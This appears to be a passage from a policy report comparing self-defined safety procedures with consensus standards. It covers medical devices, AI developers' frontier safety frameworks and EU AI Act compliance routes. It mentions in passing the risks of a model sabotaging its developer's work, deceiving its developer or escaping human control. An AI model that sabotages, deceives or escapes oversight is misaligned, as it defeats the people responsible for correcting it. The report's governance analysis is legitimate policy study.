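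DePuy recalled its ASR XL metal hip implant in 2010 after finding that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The FDA had only had to decide whether the implant was similar enough to earlier devices, known as predicates, and not whether it worked well in patients. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the implant's chain of predicates back more than five decades and found 95 different devices, including some that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often.

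This resembles the "biocreep" that drug researchers worry about, but device comparisons can also drift when a maker combines the shape of one predicate with the material of another. Each feature may have a good record even though nobody has tested them together. A drug trial, by contrast, measures how well patients do on each treatment.

Recall studies suggest that weaknesses can pass from predicates to the devices cleared on the basis of them. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that FDA-cleared devices whose predicates had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, were more than six times as likely to have such a recall themselves as devices whose predicates had not been recalled. But some types of device, such as ventilators and infusion pumps, are riskier than others regardless of their predicates. A new pump will usually have an old pump as its predicate, and both may be recalled because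 pumps are difficult to make.

In an earlier, often cited study, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 71 per cent of the devices in 113 high-risk recalls between 2005 and 2009 had come through the equivalence route, compared with 19 per cent through the FDA's full approval process. This doesn't show that equivalence is the more dangerous route, because far more devices use it. A fair comparison would compare recalls per device on each route, among devices with similar risks.

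An Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 2011 that the equivalence route could not be a reliable test of safety and effectiveness as long as it depended on similarity to an earlier device. The FDA has since allowed makers of some well-understood devices to show that a device meets the agency's performance criteria instead of testing it directly against an earlier one. A fixed benchmark stops small losses from accumulating from one device to the next, but the FDA can set one only when it knows enough about that type of device.

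### The experiment nobody has run

The Gujarat trial, the inspection studies and the work on Responsible Care all suggest that firms behave better when somebody they don't control checks them and can act on the result. Researchers disagree more about certificates, where the firm usually pays the outsiders who check it. They disagree partly about method, since nobody has assigned certificates at random, and partly about what a certificate covers.

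None of these studies randomly assigned firms to follow either a consensus standard or their own equivalent. In Gujarat, every plant faced the same pollution limits. Members of Responsible Care followed a code that their own industry had written, but the researchers compared them with companies outside the programme, not with companies following a consensus standard. Defence contractors scored themselves against the government's requirements. The evidence on checking compliance is therefore much stronger than the evidence on whether self-defined equivalents are worse than consensus standards.

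A regulator could run the missing experiment with firms whose substitutes have already passed a first review. It would choose half of them by lottery to start using their own methods and require the rest to follow the standard for two years. Because all the firms would have asked to depart from the standard, differences between firms that ask and firms that don't wouldn't distort the comparison. Independent inspectors would measure results in both groups, and the regulator would decide in advance how much worse the results under the firms' own methods could be and still be acceptable.

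Finding enough firms for the experiment would be difficult. OSHA's lottery covered 13,251 workplaces and still left some doubt about a 4 per cent change in serious injuries. Few regulators receive anywhere near that many requests to use a substitute. The experiment is most realistic for methods that a regulator can test many times in one place, such as ways of finding cracks in sample welds.

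## What AI developers' safety frameworks cite and what they do instead

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers promised to publish such documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

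When OpenAI and Anthropic mention a standard in their frameworks, they don't name an edition or list their exceptions, as the owner of an American nuclear plant does for the quality standard it follows. They decide whether a model is safe enough to release by following procedures they wrote themselves. Some of this work has no consensus standard for those procedures to replace. But standards do exist for other parts, such as internal audit, and a company that ignores them should explain why.

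### Standards in the companies' own words

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a voluntary policy and a separate document for regulators. Anthropic's voluntary policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in December 2025 the company added a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy a new California law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such plans. OpenAI's voluntary policy is its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California and European Union law, but said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

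The companies refer to outside standards in several ways:

| Where | Standard | How the company describes the link | Edition or exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | ISO 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Its approach is "informed by" them | None given |
| Same document | ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701 | Its security and privacy programme is "aligned with" them | None given |
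| Same document | SOC 2 Type II | Evaluations of this kind support the programme | None given |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | RAND's security level 4 | Security across the industry should be "roughly in line with" it | None given |
| Anthropic, security plans from October 2024 | ISO 27001 | A risk-based approach "aligned with" it | None given; Anthropic called the plans non-binding |
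| Anthropic, separate announcement | ISO 42001 | Certified | Certificate from Schellman, an accredited body |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says its approach is "informed by" ISO 42001, the NIST framework and frontier safety laws, a phrase that commits a company to very little. It adds that the approach also draws on industry best practices.

The security claims are a little stronger. ISO 27001 is a management-system standard for information security, and the other three standards extend it to cloud services and personal data. A SOC 2 Type II report is stronger evidence than a claim of alignment, because an outside accountant tests whether the company's controls worked over several months. But the company chooses which systems the report covers, and outsiders usually see it only under a confidentiality agreement. A regulator would want the report itself, along with any ISO certificates.

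RAND, a research institute rather than a standards body, has defined security levels for how well a developer protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. The highest, level 5, is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. Level 4 is the most specific outside benchmark in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but it appears only in the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

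A company can also promise an audit without naming the standard the auditor will use. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), OpenAI's framework calls for third-party auditors to check whether the security of highly capable models complies with "relevant standards". An auditor needs to know which standards those are before starting work, and readers need to know in order to understand the result.

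Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate is the strongest item in the table. Anthropic announced that Schellman had issued the certificate and described it as further assurance of its commitment to AI safety. But version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions neither the certificate nor the standard, so a reader can't tell whether the processes Schellman examined are the ones Anthropic uses to decide whether to release a model.

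### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework leave open

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation's top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society, choose controls to address them, audit itself, review the results and correct what went wrong. It must also write a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls in the standard's annex and explains why it included or excluded each one.

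Each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose one developer will release a model if safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts to get dangerous help from it, and another requires 99.9 per cent. At those rates, the second model would give one-fiftieth as many dangerous answers to the same number of attempts. Both developers could still pass the same audit and receive identical-looking certificates, as long as each documented a reason for its figure, ran the tests it said it would run and acted on the results.

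*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that risk management is only one part of what standards like ISO/IEC 42001 cover. A certificate might therefore rest largely on work unrelated to catastrophic risk. A regulator who receives one should ask for the statement of applicability, which the company doesn't have to publish, because it is the closest thing in the ISO system to a nuclear plant's list of exceptions.

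The NIST framework is less demanding because it is voluntary guidance and NIST does not certify anyone against it. Its advice is grouped under four functions: "govern" (policies and responsibilities), "map" (a system's context and possible harms), "measure" (analysis of those harms) and "manage" (the response to them). NIST deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could carry out all four functions thoroughly and still decide to accept a very high risk.

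A company that follows either document is still easier to supervise, even though its compliance is not evidence that a particular model is safe.

### The procedures that decide on a release

Most developers rely on capability thresholds. A threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the developer strengthens its safeguards when a model reaches it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine policies, including those of all seven companies named above.

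OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests that stand in for the real danger, with score levels chosen in advance. If a model reaches one of those levels, staff look for better evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model or longer evaluations by outside groups. OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment" on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

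OpenAI next considers how much risk would remain with its safeguards in place. If it finds the remaining risk acceptable, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. This record has some of the features of a safety case, and a regulator could learn a lot from it. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, which puts the burden of uncertainty on the company rather than the public.

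OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI does not specify what probability of such harm it considers "acceptable".

Anthropic's current policy centres on "Risk Reports", which the company publishes every three to six months. Company experts draft each report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects deployment. They share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must both approve the report if a major argument for going ahead is that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create.

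The table below adds the other five companies, based on what Stelling et al. and Ziosi et al. reported about the companies' 2025 frameworks. The last column gives the overall score from Stelling et al.'s assessment. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

| Company | What it looks for | Who decides or advises | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons capabilities, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | 34% |
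| OpenAI | Tiers of dangerous capability | Safety Advisory Group advises, leadership decides, a board committee can reverse | 33% |
| Meta | Threat scenarios worked back from each catastrophic outcome | A leadership team | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Thresholds for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and AI research | A safety council and unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | 20% |
| Microsoft | Capability thresholds and a risk rating for each model | Designated senior executives | 18% |
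| Amazon | "Critical Capability Thresholds" | Results above a threshold go to a senior vice-president, the chief security officer and legal counsel | 18% |
| xAI | Malicious use and loss of control, with heavy use of benchmarks | Left vague | 16% |

In most of these companies, the people who decide whether to release a model also run the business that would profit from it. OpenAI's leadership can decide without its advisory group. This is normal for a company, and ISO's risk standards give top management the final responsibility. But those standards also distinguish the managers who handle risk from the people who oversee them, and Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks vary in how clearly they make this distinction.

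### Thresholds that no standard supplies

No recognised standards body has published a consensus standard for when an AI model becomes too dangerous to release without special safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues note that the existing AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and change slowly. A developer that writes its own threshold therefore has no standard to depart from, and demanding a gap analysis would make no sense. A regulator still needs some other way to tell whether the threshold is in the right place.

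Comparing companies with each other helps a little. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for models that help people with a basic technical background to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon:

- **Anthropic's** threshold applies if the model can "significantly help" such people both to make or obtain a weapon and to deploy it, and the weapon has serious potential for catastrophic damage.
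- **OpenAI's** applies if the model gives them "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

A model might cross OpenAI's threshold but stay below Anthropic's if it helped someone make a weapon but not use it, or helped with a weapon too weak to cause a catastrophe. Neither company is obviously wrong, since OpenAI's wording would catch a problem earlier and Anthropic's is closer to the harm that people fear. But two companies could test the same model and honestly report different conclusions, and a member of the public who read that a model was "below the threshold" would have no reason to suspect this.

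OpenAI's fixed date is a sensible precaution against the gradual drift that drug researchers call "biocreep". Anthropic similarly suggests comparing the risk from new kinds of weapon to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

Companies can also redefine a threshold as they approach it. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that, for the second condition, it is not enough for AI tools to double the speed of progress compared with what it would have been without them. For example, if progress would have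 slowed to half its old speed without the tools, and the tools restore the old speed, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed.

Anthropic reasonably argues that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. But the threshold also determines when Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report that it has heavily redacted. By defining the threshold, the company partly decides when others have a right to check its work. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, which reduces the problem.

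### Measuring the frameworks against established risk management

Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI have tried to judge the frameworks against practices from older industries. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) first described what they think a good framework should contain. They observed that developers' policies generally neither built on nor cited the risk management literature, and departed from its norms without clear justification. The main gaps they identified were the lack of a well-defined limit on risk, any quantitative or semi-quantitative assessment, and a systematic search for risks.

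Their remedy begins with a risk tolerance, the most risk a developer will accept, preferably stated as a probability and a severity. The developer then measures how dangerous the model is with a "key risk indicator", such as its score on a hacking test, and how well the safeguards work with a "key control indicator". The tolerance and the measured danger together determine how strong the safeguards must be.

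An invented example shows why the tolerance matters. Suppose a developer will accept a 1 per cent chance per year that its model enables a major cyberattack. It estimates that the model would have a 10 per cent chance of doing so without safeguards, so the safeguards must remove nine-tenths of the risk. The next model is more capable, and the figure without safeguards rises to 50 per cent:

| | Risk without safeguards | Share of risk that safeguards remove | Remaining risk |
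|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| Second model, same safeguards | 50% | 90% | 5% |
| Second model, tolerance kept | 50% | 98% | 1% |

Campos and colleagues warn that a developer with no stated risk tolerance could keep the same safeguards, truthfully report that they work as well as ever, and let the risk rise fivefold. They also think that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the FAA does for catastrophic aircraft failures, and that developers should state their own until then.

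The numbers are hard to estimate. Campos and colleagues suggest breaking each route to harm into steps and asking panels of experts to estimate the probability of each step, using test results as a guide. This might work reasonably well for a familiar kind of cybercrime. But nobody has data on the later steps of a scenario in which an AI system escapes human control, so an expert's estimate might be little more than a guess. The exercise could still be useful, because a regulator can question estimates that a company has written down.

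Stelling and colleagues turned this proposal into 65 weighted criteria and scored all twelve frameworks on each, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Promises that began "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones. One researcher initially scored three of the four subject areas, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent.

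The weakest areas were often basic ones. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, and none had a real process for finding kinds of risk it hadn't already thought of. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic clearly described an executive in charge of risk, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them.

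A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best commitments would earn 75 per cent and the median was 20. This weakens the argument that the field is too new for standards. Although nobody yet knows how to measure the chance that a model will deceive its developer, governance includes practices, such as internal audit, that companies have used for decades.

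The scores need careful handling, for several reasons:

- **The benchmark is one organisation's proposal.** SaferAI wrote both the ideal framework and the scoring system, and no consensus process approved either. A score of 18 per cent doesn't mean that a company meets 18 per cent of an ISO standard.
- **SaferAI had a stake in one result.** It helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this.
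- **The scores measure promises.** A company could set a threshold far too high and still score well for having one. Another might take excellent precautions and score badly because it doesn't describe them.
- **Other assessors disagree about the ranking.** SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while a separate assessment called AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, because it also considered what companies do outside their frameworks.

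The broad finding is more reliable than any single score, because the median company would still score well below 50% if the criteria were twice as generous. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so anyone can check them.

Ziosi and colleagues compared five of the frameworks with standards, mainly ISO 31000 on risk management and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. They didn't score the frameworks. Some of them also work at SaferAI, so their assessment isn't entirely independent of that group. They found that the frameworks often leave out how a company defines risk, why it chose its thresholds, and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Most were also unclear about whether the people responsible would get enough staff and money.

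The comparison also showed that some frameworks provide for reporting serious incidents, which general risk standards do not explicitly address, and for having outsiders attack a company's safeguards, which those standards rarely include. A company that replaced its framework with ISO 31000 would gain a better structure but might lose some of its most useful checks.

### How Anthropic changed its commitments

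Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a given capability level, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

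Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are in the second group. A new "Frontier Safety Roadmap" sets public goals for the company's own work. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals, but that they are "not hard commitments".

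Anthropic still promises to delay only in certain situations. For example, if it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether such a situation applies, and an outsider will usually know even less.

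Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- **Its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected.** Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
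- **Governments had done little.** Anthropic had hoped that models crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together.
- **A single company might be unable to meet the higher levels.** RAND described its own top security level as "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development. Admitting that the old promise was unrealistic was better than keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so loosely that Anthropic was sure to meet them. Anthropic said that loosening the definitions this way would have undermined the policy's intent.

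In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter criticized Anthropic's move to a conditional policy, calling it "massive". The commenter argued that the old policy had clearly presented itself as unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant to act only when others did too, it could have said so from the start.

For a regulator, the main loss is that a breach is now harder to recognise. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its capabilities were well below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. An outsider who learned that neither was true would have known that Anthropic had broken its promise. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to release a model after publishing an argument that the benefits justify the risk, and publishing a bad argument isn't a breach.

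The public does get more information in exchange. Risk Reports must cover the risk that remains after safeguards, any noteworthy departures from earlier practice and any goals Anthropic missed. When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, they see an almost complete version and can publish criticism. They must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. These conditions are better than those that let polluting plants in Gujarat pick a compliant auditor, although Anthropic still proposes the candidates.

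Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, issuing five versions in less than five months. ANSI gives standards bodies five years to revise or reaffirm a standard. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny, such as one that let the trust demand a review. Others loosened the rules. For example, Anthropic had promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

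In an earlier revision in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third AI Safety Level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The timing was awkward, because Anthropic first activated that level the same month. It explained the change by saying that few employees could steal a model and that the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards. This may be right, but Anthropic needed only its own board's approval, while an American nuclear plant that wanted to reduce a quality commitment would first have to persuade the NRC.

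Anthropic publishes every version of its safety framework with a list of changes and the reasons for them, so outsiders can at least argue about the changes. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that without a record of changes, readers can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

### Whether companies do what they wrote

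The frameworks have changed what some companies do. Anthropic says that its policy led it to build better filters for dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but the filters exist and other developers have built similar ones.

Companies have also missed their own requirements. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed several lapses from its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they might have underestimated what it could do. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses posed more than a minimal risk.

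The missing safety margin matters more than the three days. The policy had required a sixfold margin between the models Anthropic tested and the point at which they might become dangerous. Anthropic found that its methods couldn't measure such a margin with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions and then removed the figure from the policy. Removing it was better than keeping a number that nobody could verify. But the episode shows that a precise commitment needs an adequate test, and that a company writing its own standard may not learn that its test is inadequate until it tries to comply.

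Stelling and colleagues give a more serious example. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. A draft of the framework had also included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, released in August, left those thresholds out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) credits xAI with stating thresholds for expected deaths and economic damage from malicious use, but finds no formal process for identifying risks.

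Nobody outside these companies knows how typical such lapses are. Anthropic disclosed its own, and a company that discloses nothing may look better. Anthropic's policy now requires a third-party review about once a year. The reviewer has to check only whether the company followed its main procedures, such as publishing reports on time, and not whether the reports' conclusions were right.

The conclusions are also becoming harder to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which its policy required only for models above the threshold.

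### Why developers want to keep their own procedures

Developers say that detailed rules go out of date too quickly. Anthropic's early policy listed specific controls for each AI Safety Level, but the company later found such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It also stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. In its post on the Californian law, Anthropic asked for flexible, lightweight requirements that can adapt as consensus best practices emerge, and warned against locking in technical approaches that may not make sense later.

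This is the familiar case against prescriptive standards, and it is unusually strong in AI. If a committee began drafting a test for dangerous capabilities today, several generations of models might make it too easy before it was published. But flexibility also suits the company. After its first-year review, Anthropic concluded that its policy needed both more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. A policy that leaves more room for judgement, though, has fewer definite requirements to track.

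Companies also want to avoid repeating work for several governments. OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating the European Union's code of practice, which it had already announced it would sign. Regulators benefit too, because using one document in both places gives them a common text to examine. But OpenAI notes that its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently from its compliance document, and Anthropic also keeps the legal definitions out of its voluntary policy. An outsider therefore has to read both of a company's documents to find out which promise applies.

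Anthropic has supported making some of these practices compulsory. It endorsed the Californian bill and said the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers were already doing. That makes such a law easy for established companies to accept, and it means the law starts from procedures they chose themselves.

Some developers are trying to build the missing standards. OpenAI takes part in the ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence and helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria that third parties can check. This could be valuable, since a phrase like "informed by ISO 42001" gives an assessor little to check. Whether the criteria count as a consensus standard will depend on who votes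 on them and whether people outside the industry can object and get an answer.

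## What AI laws ask of a developer that uses its own method

The European Union and several American states now regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, but let each developer design much of its own safety procedure. In the EU, a developer that doesn't follow the official code of practice has to convince a regulator that its own measures meet the law. California requires developers to publish their procedures and follow them, but doesn't set a level of safety the procedures must reach.

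### Europe's late standards

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a developer that follows a "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the request of the European Commission. The presumption starts when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Developers don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that don't must show in another way that they meet the requirements.

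In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It wanted them by April 2025, but the committees were still drafting after that date. The National Law Review reported that in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission couldn't adopt ISO/IEC 42001 in the meantime, because that standard sets no limit on the risks to health, safety and rights that the Act requires companies to control.

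The Act contains a true equivalence test for one situation. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". Under Article 41, a company that doesn't follow them must justify that its own technical solution meets the legal requirements to a level "at least equivalent".

Under Article 43, a company's choice of method can also determine who checks its compliance. A company selling certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, can assess its own conformity if it has fully applied harmonised standards. If it has used its own method, an independent body must examine its quality system and technical documents. For most other high-risk systems, the company assesses itself whichever method it uses.

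### The code of practice and "alternative adequate means"

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every developer must document its models and respect copyright. Some models also pose "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act relatively vague on how to do this.

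CEN and CENELEC have not yet produced a harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models. Until they do, a developer can rely on a code of practice. Under the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 53*), a developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Article 55 sets the same requirement for models with systemic risk.

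The code isn't a consensus standard. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with companies, researchers and campaigners, who had no vote on the text. The Commission and a board of national representatives then confirmed that it was adequate.

The code also gives a developer less protection than a harmonised standard would. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) reserved the presumption of compliance for harmonised standards and called the code a temporary tool. The law firm UGGC Avocats, however, told companies in *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication* that joining the code should bring that presumption. Developers that follow the code still benefit, because the Commission will concentrate on checking whether they keep to it and may count this in their favour when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,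 whichever is higher.

Under the guidelines, a developer that doesn't follow the code has to report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and explain how they satisfy the Act, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" against the code. The AI Office may also send it more requests for information and ask more often for access to test its models, because the Office will know less about how the developer works. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the gap analysis is only an example, so a developer could try to make its case in another way.

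The developer's measures have to be adequate under the Act itself, but they don't have to match the code. An applicant for an American nuclear licence is in a similar position when it lists its differences from the Standard Review Plan, though it can usually point to a fairly detailed regulation behind each criterion. The AI Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" risk is so general that officials will probably have to use the code to decide what is adequate. The European think tank interface expected the extra scrutiny of alternatives to make the code the practical choice for most developers.

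The public may never see the explanation given by a developer that hasn't signed the code, because the European Commission, on its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, tells these developers to submit their explanations through a confidential filing system. Outsiders can do some of the comparison themselves. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety and security measures in the code's third draft with commitments leading companies had already made. A comparison like this can show that a company has promised something similar to a measure, but not whether the company's version works as well.

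### Replacing a measure inside the code

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) can replace some of its measures. Its safety and security chapter lists 25 security measures and gives an objective for each. For example, a developer should keep a secure register of every device that stores its model weights, so that it can account for all the copies. If a listed measure doesn't suit the developer's computer systems, the developer may use another that achieves the same objective.

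The developer must justify the replacement in its "Model Report", which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale. The developer must also describe how far its security follows international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on protecting model weights. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months.

This resembles the customised approach for payment cards, but the payment card rules are stricter about checking, because an assessor must test each customised control. The AI code requires outside security reviews only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and the developer is likely to be the first to judge whether it is.

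Some of the objectives are also very easy to meet. One is "reduction of the risk of social engineering", meaning attempts to trick staff into giving away access, and the listed measure is a filter for suspicious email. Almost any substitute would reduce that risk a little. The developer's overall "Security Goal" is stricter because it specifies which attackers the security measures must stop. But the developer writes that goal too, so a company that planned only for ordinary criminals could justify weaker substitutes than one that planned for foreign intelligence services. The code limits this choice by requiring the developer to consider its models' current and expected capabilities, so the AI Office could object to a goal that is too modest.

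A recital, which explains the code's purpose without adding a duty, is more favorable to substitutes. In it, the signatories agree that if a developer can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently, others should consider adopting its method. But the recital doesn't allow a developer to skip measures elsewhere in the chapter.

The rules on outside testing are harder to avoid. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, with two exceptions:

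- **Nobody suitable was available.** The developer must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
- **The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.** It must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would.

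The second exception could have allowed the drift seen with medical devices, where each product needs to resemble only the one before it. The code limits this by requiring the earlier model to have completed a full risk assessment, or to have been on sale before the code came out in July 2025. The sale-date option is weaker, since a model from 2024 might never have had an assessment as thorough as the code's. If the earlier model later proves unsuitable for comparison, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

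According to the copy of the code in *AI Act Documents*, signatories meet its governance measure on responsibilities if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk and the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. A company with a different structure can still comply, but has to show that it has defined the responsibilities clearly.

### Signatories, xAI and Meta

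The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Because the guidelines treat each chapter separately, xAI loses the code's benefits only for the two chapters it did not sign.

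Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), Meta worried that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe, and argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. If a code requires more than the law does, a company can reasonably refuse it and prove compliance directly.

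Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI, and signing is not evidence that a company's models are safer. But the AI Office can start checking OpenAI against commitments whose wording it already knows, while it has to find out what Meta does before it can judge whether that is adequate.

### What the Commission has asked so far

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, wrote that the AI Office now expected companies either to have signed the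 code or to be meeting its three chapters in another way. If officials take that view, they will use the code's chapters to decide what to examine, even at a company that rejected them.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about security, testing by outside experts and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the Office.

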